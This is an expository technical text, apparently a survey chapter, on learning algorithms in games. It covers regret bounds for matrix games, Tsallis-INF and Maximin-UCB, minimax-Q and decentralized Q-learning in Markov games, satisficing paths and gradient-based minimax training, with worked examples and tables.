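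*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improved the dependence on the number of actions d. The algorithm works in phases, each starting from a pair of strategies with a known bound on its gap. Two auxiliary learners search for a pair with a smaller gap, while the players use a weighted average of the starting pair and the auxiliary strategies. Both players weight each round equally, so their payoffs cancel as in the regret proof above, and if the auxiliary learners have low regret, their average strategies have a small gap. When the auxiliary strategies make up three quarters of the players' average, the bound on the gap has at least halved and the next phase begins.

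The table compares the guarantees without constants and logarithms. Its last column sets d = 10 and t = 1,000,000.

| Feedback | Result | Gap in round t | Rounds for gap ε | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 (root mean square) | (d/t)^(1/4) | d/ε⁴ | 0.056 |
| Own payoff | Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | d² · t^(−1/4) | d⁸/ε⁴ | 3.2 |
| Payoff and opponent's action | Hait and colleagues | d² · t^(−1/2) | d⁴/ε² | 0.1 |
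| Payoff and opponent's action | Zhang | (d/t)^(1/2) | d/ε² | 0.003 |

After a million rounds, that bound is still uninformative, because 3.2 exceeds any possible gap in these games. Zhang derived the bound's factor of d² from the proof, and a sharper analysis might reduce it. Zhang's own rate is the best possible up to logarithms, because if all columns are identical, the row player faces d options with unknown average payoffs, and finding a good one takes on the order of d/ε² samples. However, with a 5% chance of failure, the logarithms multiply the 0.003 in the example by about 84, before any constant.

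All these last-iterate guarantees assume that both players run the same algorithm.

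## Securing the pure maximin value against an arbitrary opponent

A learner who faces an unknown opponent cannot assume that the opponent runs the same algorithm. A no-regret rule still secures the value V of a zero-sum game in the long run. But if the learner doesn't know the payoffs either, it loses some payoff while it learns them. The benchmark determines how fast this loss must grow.

### Three measures of the loss

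Let the learner be the row player, let P be its pure maximin value, and let E be its expected total payoff over T rounds.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Pure-strategy maximin regret | T · P − E |
| Nash-value regret | T · V − E |
| External regret | expected total of the best fixed row in hindsight − E |

Ito and colleagues introduced the first measure in 2026. Each measure is at least as large as the one above it. The second is at least as large as the first because P ≤ V. The third is at least as large as the second because the best fixed row in hindsight earns at least as much as any mixture, including the mixed maximin strategy, which would have earned at least V per round on average against any opponent.

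Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads in 60 of 100 rounds, and the learner tosses a fair coin. The learner's expected total is 0, while always showing heads would have earned 60 − 40 = 20. With P = −1 and V = 0, the learner's regrets relative to P, V and the best fixed action are −100, 0 and 20.

External regret cannot grow more slowly than √T in general, even if the learner knows the game. If the opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin, every learner has an expected payoff of 0 in each round. But after 10,000 rounds one side has usually come up more often, and playing the best response to that side in every round would have earned about 80 on average. Every learning rule therefore has an expected external regret of about 0.8√T against this opponent. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) proves a bound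 of this order for every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium uses all actions.

External regret can also be large when the learner is doing well. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can choose rock with a probability so close to 1/3 that the learner cannot detect the difference in T rounds, and paper otherwise. Maiti and colleagues show that against this opponent, any learner whose external regret is at most T/10 earns at least 0.23 per round, in a game whose value is 0. Its external regret is still of order √T.

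*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses a worst-case benchmark outside game theory. It studies decisions under imprecise probabilities, where each decision leads to a set of possible distributions and nature may pick any of them, and it compares the learner with the decision whose worst case is best. In a matrix game, each row gives one such set because the opponent can choose any mixture of columns, so the benchmark is the pure maximin value.

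### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin designed Tsallis-INF for a single learner choosing among actions with noisy payoffs. It is an FTRL rule with a square-root regularizer, and it needs only the learner's own payoffs, which lie between −1 and 1. The learner keeps an estimated total G(a) for every action, starting at 0. In round t it does the following:

1. It finds the number λ, larger than every G(a), for which the probabilities x(a) = 4t/(λ − G(a))² add up to 1.
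2. It draws an action from these probabilities and receives a noisy payoff r.
3. It adds 1 − (1 − r)/x(a) to the total of the action it played, and 1 to every other total.

As in the earlier version of FTRL for bandit feedback, dividing by x(a) keeps each total correct on average. With two actions, both start with probability 1/2. If the learner plays the first action and receives −1, the totals become −3 and 1, and the first action's probability falls to 0.16.

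If the opponent always plays the same column, a row whose payoff is Δ below the best row's has a cumulative payoff about Δt lower after t rounds. The learner then plays it with probability about 4t/(Δt)² = 4/(Δ²t). Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the row adds about 4/(Δt) to the expected regret in round t and about (4/Δ) · log T over T rounds.

An opponent who changes columns can make a bad row look good, but Ito and colleagues proved bounds that hold against every opponent, including one who reacts to the learner's past actions. At a strict pure equilibrium, the gap of each other row is what the learner would lose by switching to it, and the gap of each other column is what the opponent would lose by switching to it. Let m be the number of rows, S the sum of 1/gap over the other rows, and g the smallest column gap.

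| Game | Bound on pure-strategy maximin regret |
|---|---|
| Any | 8√(mT) + 2 |
| With a strict pure equilibrium | 361 · (1 + 1/g) · S · (1 + log T) |
| With P below V | 16m/(V − P) + 2 |

The last bound does not grow with T. The learner's external regret is at most 8√(mT) + 2, so its shortfall from T · P is at most 8√(mT) + 2 − (V − P)T. This expression reaches a maximum of 16m/(V − P) + 2 and then falls, because the learner's average payoff approaches V, which exceeds P. Any rule with external regret of order √(mT) has a similar guarantee.

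In matching pennies the bound is 16 · 2/1 + 2 = 34, but it is uninformative because P = −1 and no player can lose more than 1 per round. The bound is more informative for the game with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1), where P = 0.25 and V = 0.5. There it is 130, which the expression reaches after 512 rounds. After 2,048 rounds the shortfall is at most 2, whereas a learner who received 0 in every round would be 512 short.

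Ito and colleagues state this result for all games without a pure equilibrium, but it does not cover those where P = V, such as the earlier game with rows (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

### Why the opponent's deviations pay for themselves

The proof for games with a strict pure equilibrium compares two effects of the opponent's deviations. Let r be the learner's equilibrium row, and suppose the opponent plays a column other than its equilibrium column in C rounds on average. In each of those rounds, row r gives a payoff of at least P + g. Always playing r would therefore have earned at least T · P + C · g, so the learner's pure-strategy maximin regret is at most its regret against r minus C · g.

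The deviations also confuse the learner, because another row may pay more than r in those rounds. With Tsallis-INF, the regret against r is at most

361 · S · (1 + log T) + 38 · √(C · S · (1 + log T)).

The confusion grows like √C, but the gain C · g grows in proportion to C, so beyond a certain number of deviations, each further one helps the learner. At the worst C, the confusion exceeds the gain by 361 · S · (1 + log T)/g. Adding the first term gives the bound in the table.

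The constants are large, and Ito and colleagues did not try to reduce them. With two actions per player and gaps of 1, the bound is 722 · (1 + log T), which falls below the general √T bound only after about 880,000 rounds.

The argument fails if the pure equilibrium is not strict, because the opponent may then be able to deviate without lowering its own payoff. Suppose one row gives the learner payoffs (0, 0) across the two columns, the other gives (0, −1), and the learner does not know which row is which. If the opponent plays the second column with probability 1/√T, the good row averages 0 and the bad row averages −1/√T. The learner needs on the order of T rounds to tell them apart from noisy payoffs, so it plays the bad row in a constant fraction of rounds and loses on the order of √T in total. No learning rule that uses only the learner's own payoffs can avoid this loss.

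### The price of a hostile opponent

The strict case also has a price that no such rule can avoid. In this game, the only payoffs are 1 and −1, and the table gives their averages:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Bottom** | −0.05 | 0.95 |

(Top, Left) is a strict equilibrium, and both gaps are 0.05. If the opponent plays Right with probability 0.02, Top averages 0.001 and Bottom −0.03. The opponent gives up almost nothing against Top, but Bottom now looks nearly as good. The learner needs on the order of 1/0.031², or about 1,000, rounds to detect this difference of 0.031. Until then it cannot tell this game from the one with the rows swapped. Ito and colleagues' argument implies that, in one of the two games, the learner loses at least 1.5 in the first 947 rounds. The opponent can then return to Left for good, so the learner never recovers the loss.

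In general, an opponent can force a loss of order 1/(row gap × column gap) if T is large enough. The upper bound for Tsallis-INF depends on the gaps in the same way but has an extra factor of log T.

Learning is easier if the opponent is learning too, because an opponent who wants to earn payoff learns to stop deviating, while a hostile one accepts small losses to keep the learner confused. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that when both players use Tsallis-INF in a game with a unique pure equilibrium, each player's external regret grows like log T times the sum of all the inverse gaps, instead of their product. With the gaps of 0.05 above, the factor is 20 + 20 = 40 instead of 20 · 20 = 400. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on the sum by more than a constant factor in general,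 even if it controls both players.

In these games the players' current strategies converge as well, with an expected duality gap that shrinks at least as fast as about 1/√t.

### Maximin-UCB

A learner who sees the opponent's actions can estimate each cell of the payoff table separately. Maximin-UCB, also from the 2026 paper by Ito and colleagues, gives every cell an optimistic estimate. For a cell that the players have reached N times, this is

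average payoff so far + √((4 log T + 2 log(1 + N))/N),

and for a cell they have never reached it is 1, the highest possible payoff. In each round the learner plays the row whose smallest estimate is largest.

With high probability, all the estimates are at least as high as the true payoffs. The smallest estimate in the pure maximin row is then at least P, so the smallest estimate in the row the learner chooses is at least P too. Whatever column the opponent picks, the estimate of the resulting cell is therefore at least P. If the cell's true payoff is P − Δ, this is possible only while the uncertainty is still large, which limits the cell to about 24 · (log T)/Δ² visits. (The published proof has 6 instead of 24, because it overlooks that the average itself can be too high.) Each visit costs Δ, so the total loss is at most about

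24 · log T · (the sum of 1/Δ over all cells that pay less than P).

The opponent can prevent the learner from exploring a column by never playing it, but an unplayed column adds nothing to the learner's regret. The bound also holds in games without a strict pure equilibrium. For example, in the game with rows (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), two cells are below P, each by 1, so the regret grows at most like log T.

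Neither algorithm has the better bound in every game. The table compares them in two games with a strict equilibrium at the top left, where P = V = 0. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies log T, without constants.

| Rows of the game | Row gap | Column gap | Cells below P | Tsallis-INF | Maximin-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (−1, −0.01) | 1 | 1 | −1 and −0.01 | 1 | 101 |
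| (0, 0.01), (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | −1 | 100 | 1 |

Ito and colleagues' text swaps the two gaps of the second game. This doesn't change the result, because the bound depends on their product. With the constants from the proofs, the factors are 722 and 2,424 in the first game and about 36,000 and 24 in the second.

In the first game, if the opponent plays the second column, the learner gets 1 whenever it plays the top row, and these gains quickly outweigh any losses from confusion. Maximin-UCB's bound does not include these gains, and the algorithm's estimates must become precise enough to distinguish −0.01 from 0. In the second game, if the opponent plays the second column with probability 0.495, the bottom row averages −0.01 and the top row 0.005, so a learner who sees only payoffs needs thousands of rounds to tell them apart. A learner who also sees the columns soon finds that the bottom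 row gives −1 in the first column. It is an open question whether one algorithm can have both guarantees.

Ito and colleagues extend both methods to games with very many actions, where each action is a list of d numbers and the payoff is linear in each player's list. When the learner sees the opponent's actions, the bound depends on d but not on the number of actions. When it doesn't, the part of the bound that grows with T depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, but a term that doesn't depend on T grows slightly faster than the number of actions.

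### Securing the value of the game instead

In a game without a pure equilibrium, a learner can have zero pure-strategy maximin regret and still earn much less than V. Nash-value regret measures this loss. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020) studied it for learners who see the opponent's actions in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*. One of their algorithms resembles Maximin-UCB but plays the mixed maximin strategy of the optimistic table, and its regret against any opponent is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Thompson sampling, which plays the best strategy for a payoff table drawn at random from the learner's beliefs, fails badly in this setting.

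Maiti and colleagues found that several natural methods cannot reduce their total loss below order √T, even in easy two-by-two games. Consider again the game with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1). If the opponent tosses a fair coin, both rows have an expected payoff of 0.5, so a learner that looks only at its rows' payoffs may play each half the time. If the opponent then shifts probability δ towards the first column, the expected payoffs become 0.5 + 0.5δ and 0.5 − δ, and playing the rows equally often earns 0.25δ less than 0.5 per round. When δ is of order 1/√T, the learner cannot detect the shift in time, and its total loss is of order √T. All the usual no-regret rules are therefore limited to this rate.

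Always playing the maximin strategy of the estimated table also fails, because an opponent who best-responds in every round exploits each estimation error. The optimistic algorithm has a similar weakness. In the game with rows (2/3, 0) and (0, 1/3), the opponent can play close to equilibrium for half the time and best-respond afterwards. The optimistic estimates keep the learner's strategy on one side of the maximin strategy, and the learner corrects this too slowly.

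The learner can fix this by reacting to the columns the opponent plays. Maiti and colleagues' algorithm starts near the estimated maximin strategy and, after each round, takes a small step towards the rows that do better against the column just played. If the opponent keeps exploiting an error by playing one column, these steps move the learner towards the correct strategy, and if the opponent still plays that column afterwards, the learner earns more than V. The regret then grows like (log T)² in any fixed game, and this works for games of any size if the learner observes a noisy version of the whole table in each round. In simulations with up to 100 actions per player, the algorithm's regret grew more slowly than that of multiplicative weights or the estimated maximin strategy.

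If the learner sees only the payoff of the cell reached, Maiti and colleagues' guarantee covers only two-by-two games. In larger games, the opponent can play some columns much less often than others, which makes some estimates far less accurate. Zhang's algorithm, which has the (log T)² guarantee for all finite games, treats cells with too few observations as if their payoff were 1. It then picks out differences between columns that it can estimate reliably, starting with the most accurate. Finally, it adjusts the strategy after each round, within a range proportional to the uncertainty of each difference. These adjustments gain enough extra payoff from the opponent's uneven play to offset the loss from the less accurate estimates.

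The constants in these guarantees depend on the game and can be very large. For two-by-two games, Maiti and colleagues' bound is of order (log T)/Δ³ + (log T)²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. In the game with rows (0, 0.01) and (−1, 1), this is 1,000,000 · log T + 10,000 · (log T)². Since P = V in this game, Maximin-UCB secures the same value with a bound of about 24 · log T.

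### Finding the answer by sampling

A learner with a simulator can choose both players' actions, so it can test any cell before playing. Only the number of samples matters during learning, not the losses. According to *Maximin Action Identification* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen, 2016), no algorithm can be optimal both for minimizing losses during learning and for minimizing the number of samples.

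"Maximin Action Identification: A New Bandit Framework for Games" studies a game in which player A moves, player B sees the move and replies, and A wins with a probability that depends on both moves. Because B sees A's move, A cannot gain by randomising, so A's best choice is the pure maximin action, whether or not the table of win probabilities has a pure equilibrium. The model simplifies the search used by programs that play games like Go, where each sample is one simulated game played to the end.

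M-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for every cell. In each row, the critical cell is the one with the lowest lower limit. The algorithm repeatedly samples the critical cell of the row that currently looks best, along with whichever critical cell in the other rows has the highest upper limit. It stops when every lower limit in the leading row exceeds at least one upper limit in each other row.

Suppose A's winning probabilities are:

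| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Move 1** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Move 2** | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The difficulty of a cell is 1/d², where d is either the distance from the smallest entry in its row to 0.5, the midpoint between the two rows' worst cases, or the distance from the cell to that smallest entry, whichever is larger. The four cells have difficulties of 100, 11, 100 and 4, which add up to 215. For a small error probability δ, M-LUCB needs at most about 4 · 215 · log(1/δ) = 860 · log(1/δ) samples on average. For a variant that samples one cell at a time, a more precise bound for two-by-two games gives 464 · log(1/δ), or about 2,100 samples at δ = 1%. The two worst-case cells account for 200 of the 215, because a few samples are enough to show that B's other replies are poor.

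*Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games* (Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti, 2019) extends this approach to games with infinitely many strategies, such as the angle for firing a missile. It assumes that similar strategies have similar payoffs, so sampling one strategy also gives information about those near it. One of its algorithms is designed to reach a chosen confidence with as few samples as possible, and the other to reach the highest confidence with a fixed number of samples. Both needed far fewer samples than M-LUCB in experiments on finite games.

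When both players move at once, the natural target is a pure equilibrium. To confirm one, a learner need only check that its payoff is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. Each comparison takes on the order of 1/gap² samples, and summing these terms over all other rows and columns gives the best possible order for the total. Maiti and co-authors achieved this order in 2024, up to logarithmic factors, with Midsearch, an algorithm that controls both players.

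Two players who use Tsallis-INF can also find the equilibrium without coordinating. Ito and colleagues (2025) prove that, after enough rounds, both players' most frequent actions are their equilibrium actions with probability at least 3/4. The number of rounds required is on the order of the sum of all inverse gaps, divided by the smallest gap. The players can raise the probability of success by repeating the whole run and taking the most common result.

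This takes at most about √m times as many samples as the optimum, where m is the larger number of actions. In a 256-by-256 game where each player has one wrong action with a gap of 0.01 and 254 with a gap of 0.2, the two formulas give about 274,000 and 33,000 samples before constants, a ratio of about 8. Nobody knows whether players who learn separately need these extra samples. The players also have to know roughly how large the gaps are to tell when they have played long enough.

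## Reinforcement learning in games that unfold over time

The learners in the previous sections face the same payoffs in every round. In football or traffic, an action also changes the situation the players face next. In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards which action to take in each situation, but researchers designed most of the methods for a single agent.

### Markov games

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, adds a finite set of states to a normal-form game. In each round, the players see the current state s and choose their actions simultaneously. Player i receives a payoff rᵢ(s, a), where a is the action profile, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Each player wants a high expected sum of payoffs, where a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework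 for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that one can think of γ as the probability that the game continues after each round.

A stationary policy assigns a mixed strategy to each state, and a deterministic one assigns a single action to each. A pure equilibrium is now a profile of deterministic stationary policies in which no player can raise their expected total from any starting state by changing only their own policy. A maximin policy maximizes the expected total that a player can guarantee against any opponent.

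Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, study a prisoner's dilemma with two states. We can use these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The state is Trust if both players cooperated in the last round and Distrust otherwise, except that it is reversed in 10% of rounds. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. The Markov game has two pure equilibria. In one, both players always defect and get 0. In the other, both cooperate in Trust and defect in Distrust, and each has an expected discounted total of 13.6 starting from Trust. A player who defects once in Trust gains 1 immediately but probably moves the game to Distrust, which lowers the expected total to 9.4. The cooperative equilibrium exists only if γ is at least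 5/12. The maximin policy is always to defect, which guarantees at least 0.

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined stochastic games and showed that a zero-sum game with discounting has a value in every state, which both players can secure with stationary policies. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Fink and Takahashi later showed that discounted games with any number of players have an equilibrium in stationary policies. Players may have to randomise, so a pure equilibrium need not exist.

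### Minimax-Q

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, let Q(s, a, o) be the learner's expected total if the players choose a and o in state s and play optimally afterwards. Let V(s) be the value of state s. Then

Q(s, a, o) = r(s, a, o) + γ · the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, o) · V(s′),

V(s) = max over x of min over o of the sum over a of x(a) · Q(s, a, o).

Each state therefore has its own payoff matrix, whose entries include future payoffs, and V(s) is the value of that matrix. Given the rules of the game, a computer can find V by starting from any guess and applying the two equations repeatedly. If the guess is off by at most e in every state, every matrix entry is off by at most γe, and so is the value of every matrix. The error therefore shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time.

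For example, suppose an attacker and a defender each choose left or right. If they choose different sides, the attacker scores 1 and the game ends. Otherwise they play another round, with discount factor γ = 0.9. A defender who knows the attacker's deterministic policy can block it forever, so the pure maximin value is 0. An attacker who chooses each side with probability ½ gets V = ½ + ½ · 0.9V, so V ≈ 0.91.

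Minimax-Q learns these numbers without knowing the transition probabilities. After each round, the learner updates one entry and then solves the matrix for that state again:

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, o) + α · [r + γ · V(s′)],

where α is a step size. Suppose that all the attacker's estimates start at 1 and α = 0.5. If the defender blocks on the left, that entry falls to 0.95. Right now seems to guarantee 1, so the attacker goes right. If the defender blocks there too, that entry also falls to 0.95, and the attacker switches to choosing each side half the time. The estimates converge to the true values if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state and α falls at a suitable rate.

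The learner's policy then secures the value of the game against any opponent, including one who reacts to the whole history of play. If the estimates of Q are off by at most e, the policy guarantees at least V(s) − 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, errors of 0.01 can lower this guarantee by up to 0.2.

Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's actions, in a football game on a 4-by-5 grid. Each learner trained for a million steps against either a random player or a copy of itself. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it.

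| Method and training opponent | Won against a random player | Won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, itself | 99.3% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4% | 0% |
| Q-learning, itself | 99.5% | 0% |

The Q-learners had deterministic policies, which their challengers learned to block completely. A maximin policy would have won half its games, so minimax-Q had not yet converged. Its caution also made it slower to finish games. After training against the random player, the Q-learner completed 11,300 games against it in 100,000 steps, while minimax-Q completed 6,500.

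If the players take turns, as in backgammon, a deterministic policy can guarantee the value of the game, so the learner can replace the matrix calculation with V(s) = max over a of min over o of Q(s, a, o).

### Zero-sum Markov games without seeing the opponent

Minimax-Q requires the learner to see the opponent's actions and to estimate a value for every pair of actions. In V-learning, each player estimates only the value of each state. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, extend a version that Bai, Jin and Yu designed for two-player zero-sum games. They consider games that last H rounds and then restart. Each player runs a separate no-regret rule for every state and round, using the player's own reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the payoff.

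After a number of episodes of order

H⁵ · S · A/ε²,

up to logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the larger number of actions, the players have an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain more than ε by deviating from it. In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs cancel, as they do for regret in matrix games. The duality gap of their separate policies is therefore at most 2ε. With H = 10, S = 20, ten actions each and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2 billion episodes. An algorithm that estimates the full table of payoffs and transitions has a bound of H⁴ · S² · A²/ε², or 40 billion.

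The guarantee covers a policy that replays the strategies of randomly chosen past episodes, so it concerns average play. Other methods update some estimates more slowly than others. In one, by Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, each player follows the gradient of their own payoff, but one learns much faster than the other.

### Why independent learners face a moving environment

A player who aims for a pure equilibrium could simply use Q-learning as if alone:

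Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b)].

If the other players keep their policies fixed, they are part of the environment, and the player learns a best response. If they are learning too, the values the player is trying to estimate keep changing. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in Trust is worth 13.6 and defecting 9.4 against a partner who cooperates in Trust. If the partner starts always defecting, the same two actions are worth −1 and 0. The player's old estimates are now wrong, and the partner may change again before the player corrects them.

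In games with a single state, Q-learning with smoothed choices behaves much like smoothed fictitious play. According to Arslan and Yüksel, this form of Q-learning converges in two-player games that are zero-sum or have common payoffs, but can oscillate forever in Shapley's three-by-three game.

### Q-learning in phases

Arslan and Yüksel solve this problem by having the players change their policies only at the end of long phases. Each player does the following:

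1. It keeps one deterministic policy throughout the phase, but chooses a random action with a small probability ρ.
2. It runs Q-learning on its own payoffs during the phase.
3. At the end, it keeps its policy if the policy is within a small tolerance of optimal in every state.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the policy with probability λ, and switches to a randomly chosen near-optimal policy if not.

Within a phase, the others' behaviour is fixed, so each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Between phases, the players follow the best-response dynamic with inertia, choosing whole policies instead of actions. The method therefore works in weakly acyclic Markov games, where every profile of deterministic policies has a best-response path to a pure equilibrium. If the phases are long enough and ρ and the tolerance are small enough, the players are at a pure equilibrium in each sufficiently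 late phase with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the policies almost surely converge. The players need not know that other players exist, but every state must be reachable from every other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a partner who cooperates only in Trust is to do the same, and the best response to any of the other three policies is to always defect. The game is therefore weakly acyclic. The values of two actions in the same state differ by at least 1, so the tolerance must be below 1. If λ = 1/2 and the players start with random policies and learn accurately, they end up cooperating only in Trust with probability 1/4 and always defecting with probability 3/4.

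Even if all players have the same payoffs, Arslan and Yüksel's method may settle on an inferior equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives a rule that leads teams to an optimal policy. Arslan and Yüksel's method also requires all players to start and end their phases at the same time, a requirement that *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) sets out to remove. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) studies how long the phases must be, which Arslan and Yüksel do not calculate.

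Arslan and Yüksel also give a version for games where better responses, but not necessarily best responses, lead to an equilibrium. Each player evaluates its current policy and one randomly chosen alternative during a phase, and may switch if the alternative is better. This version covers more games, but each player must maintain two sets of estimates.

### Markov potential games

A Markov game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ of the players' policies such that, whenever one player alone changes policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's expected total payoff. The main example is games in which all players have the same payoffs. Such games are weakly acyclic if they have finitely many states, so Q-learning in phases works in them.

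It is not enough for the game in each state to have a potential. The prisoner's dilemma has one in every single round, but the Markov game does not. Suppose both players always defect and the game starts in Trust. Four changes of policy lead back to the same point:

| Change | Gain to the player who changes |
|---|---|
| Player 1 starts cooperating in Trust | −1.9 |
| Player 2 starts always cooperating | 4.7 |
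| Player 1 returns to always defecting | 6.8 |
| Player 2 returns to always defecting | 10 |

The changes in a potential would add up to 0, but these gains add up to about 19.5.

In a Markov potential game, players can learn at the same time without phases. Under independent policy gradient, each player repeatedly adjusts its policy slightly in the direction that raises its own expected total. Because a change in one player's policy changes that total and Φ by the same amount, every player is also following the gradient of Φ, so small simultaneous steps raise Φ. Song and colleagues report that Leonardos and co-authors proved convergence to an ε-approximate equilibrium using on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes. The proof assumes that the players' policies visit the relevant states often enough.

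Song and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-CA, needs no such assumption and always ends at an approximate pure equilibrium. In each step, every player in turn uses single-agent reinforcement learning to look for a better policy while the others keep theirs. Only the player with the largest estimated improvement then switches, and the algorithm stops when no improvement exceeds ε/2. Every switch raises Φ, so the process ends within 4M/ε steps, where M is the largest possible value of Φ. The total number of episodes is of order

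M · H³ · S · (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε³

up to logarithms, where Aᵢ is the number of actions of player i. The players have to coordinate, because they take turns and compare their improvements.

Song and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

H² · (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε²

episodes to find an ε-approximate pure equilibrium, even if all players have the same payoffs. If the players could all test their actions in the same episodes at no extra cost, the largest number of actions would matter instead of the sum. But the sum is still far better than the product. Ten players with five actions each have only 50 actions in total, but nearly 10 million action profiles. In general games, by contrast, finding even an approximate mixed equilibrium can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players.

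A large gap remains between the two bounds. For those ten players with H = 10, S = 20 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 500,000 episodes and Nash-CA's bound is about 100 billion. The second figure assumes M = 100, the largest value possible with payoffs between 0 and 1.

### Satisficing paths

Outside weakly acyclic games, players may need to experiment whenever they are dissatisfied. The resulting sequence of strategy profiles is a satisficing path: players who are already best-responding keep their strategies, and the others may switch to any. If players can use only pure strategies, there may be no such path to an equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues give this example:

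| | C | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T, L). At (M, C), only the column player is dissatisfied. If the column player switches to R, only the row player is dissatisfied, and if the column player switches to L, the row player is still satisfied with M. The players are never both dissatisfied, so they can never move to (T, L) together.

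Mixed strategies offer a way out. If the column player switches from C to playing C with probability 0.4 and R with probability 0.6, the row player would do better with B than with M, and the column player would do better with R alone. Both are now dissatisfied, so both may switch, and they can move directly to (T, L).

*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, 2024) proves that in every finite normal-form game with n players, a satisficing path in mixed strategies leads from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium in at most n rounds of changes. Along the path, the dissatisfied players choose strategies that leave them dissatisfied and make at least one more player dissatisfied. If everyone becomes dissatisfied, they can all switch to an equilibrium together. If the dissatisfied players cannot make anyone else dissatisfied, they switch to an equilibrium among themselves,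 given the satisfied players' strategies. The satisfied players are still best-responding there, so it is an equilibrium of the whole game.

The theorem removes a possible obstacle for learners who keep a strategy that works and experiment otherwise. If some game had a starting point with no satisficing path to equilibrium, every such learner would have been unable to reach equilibrium from that point.

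But the proof does not provide a learning algorithm. It uses full knowledge of the game to construct each step, and the last step may jump to an equilibrium that is hard to compute. Players who draw mixed strategies at random would hit an exact equilibrium with probability zero. They would have to accept approximate best responses, and it is not known in general whether satisficing paths always exist in that case. Earlier work showed that they do in two-player games and symmetric games, including Markov games of both types. For other Markov games with more than two players, the question is open even for exact best responses, because the proof relies on each player's payoff being linear in that player's own probabilities.

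Yongacoglu and colleagues modify a Q-learning algorithm that runs in phases, changing its last step so that a dissatisfied player may switch to any deterministic policy, not just a near-optimal one. The players then reach a pure equilibrium in every Markov game where satisficing paths in deterministic policies lead to one, including some games that are not weakly acyclic. In a simulation with two players, two states and three actions, equilibria became more frequent over 300 phases of 30,000 rounds each. Each player had only nine policies to choose from, compared with about 95 trillion in a game with 20 states and five actions.

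## Training two neural networks against each other by gradients

In the last simulation, each player had only nine policies. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, so a player cannot try every strategy. Instead, each player repeatedly changes its parameters a little along the gradient of its payoff, the direction that increases the payoff fastest.

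Let x be the parameters of one network, y those of the other, and f(x, y) the first player's loss, which equals the second player's gain. Each parameter vector is a pure strategy, even if the network acts at random. The minimax theorem applies to mixed strategies because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities. It extends to functions that are convex in x and concave in y, if the allowed parameters form closed, bounded and convex sets. With neural networks, f is usually neither convex in x nor concave in y, so a pure equilibrium may not exist.

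### Why it matters who moves first

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* by Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) includes the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where the first player chooses x to minimize f and the second chooses y to maximize it. If the first player commits to some x, the second can choose y = π/2 − x, which makes f equal to 1. If the second player commits first, the first can choose x = −π/2 − y, which makes f equal to −1. The max-min is therefore −1 and the min-max is 1. At a pure equilibrium f would have to equal both, so there is none.

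The game is a continuous version of matching pennies. Either player can guarantee an average payoff of 0 by drawing their own variable, x or y, uniformly between 0 and 2π. But to play such a mixed strategy with networks, a player would have to train and store many of them.

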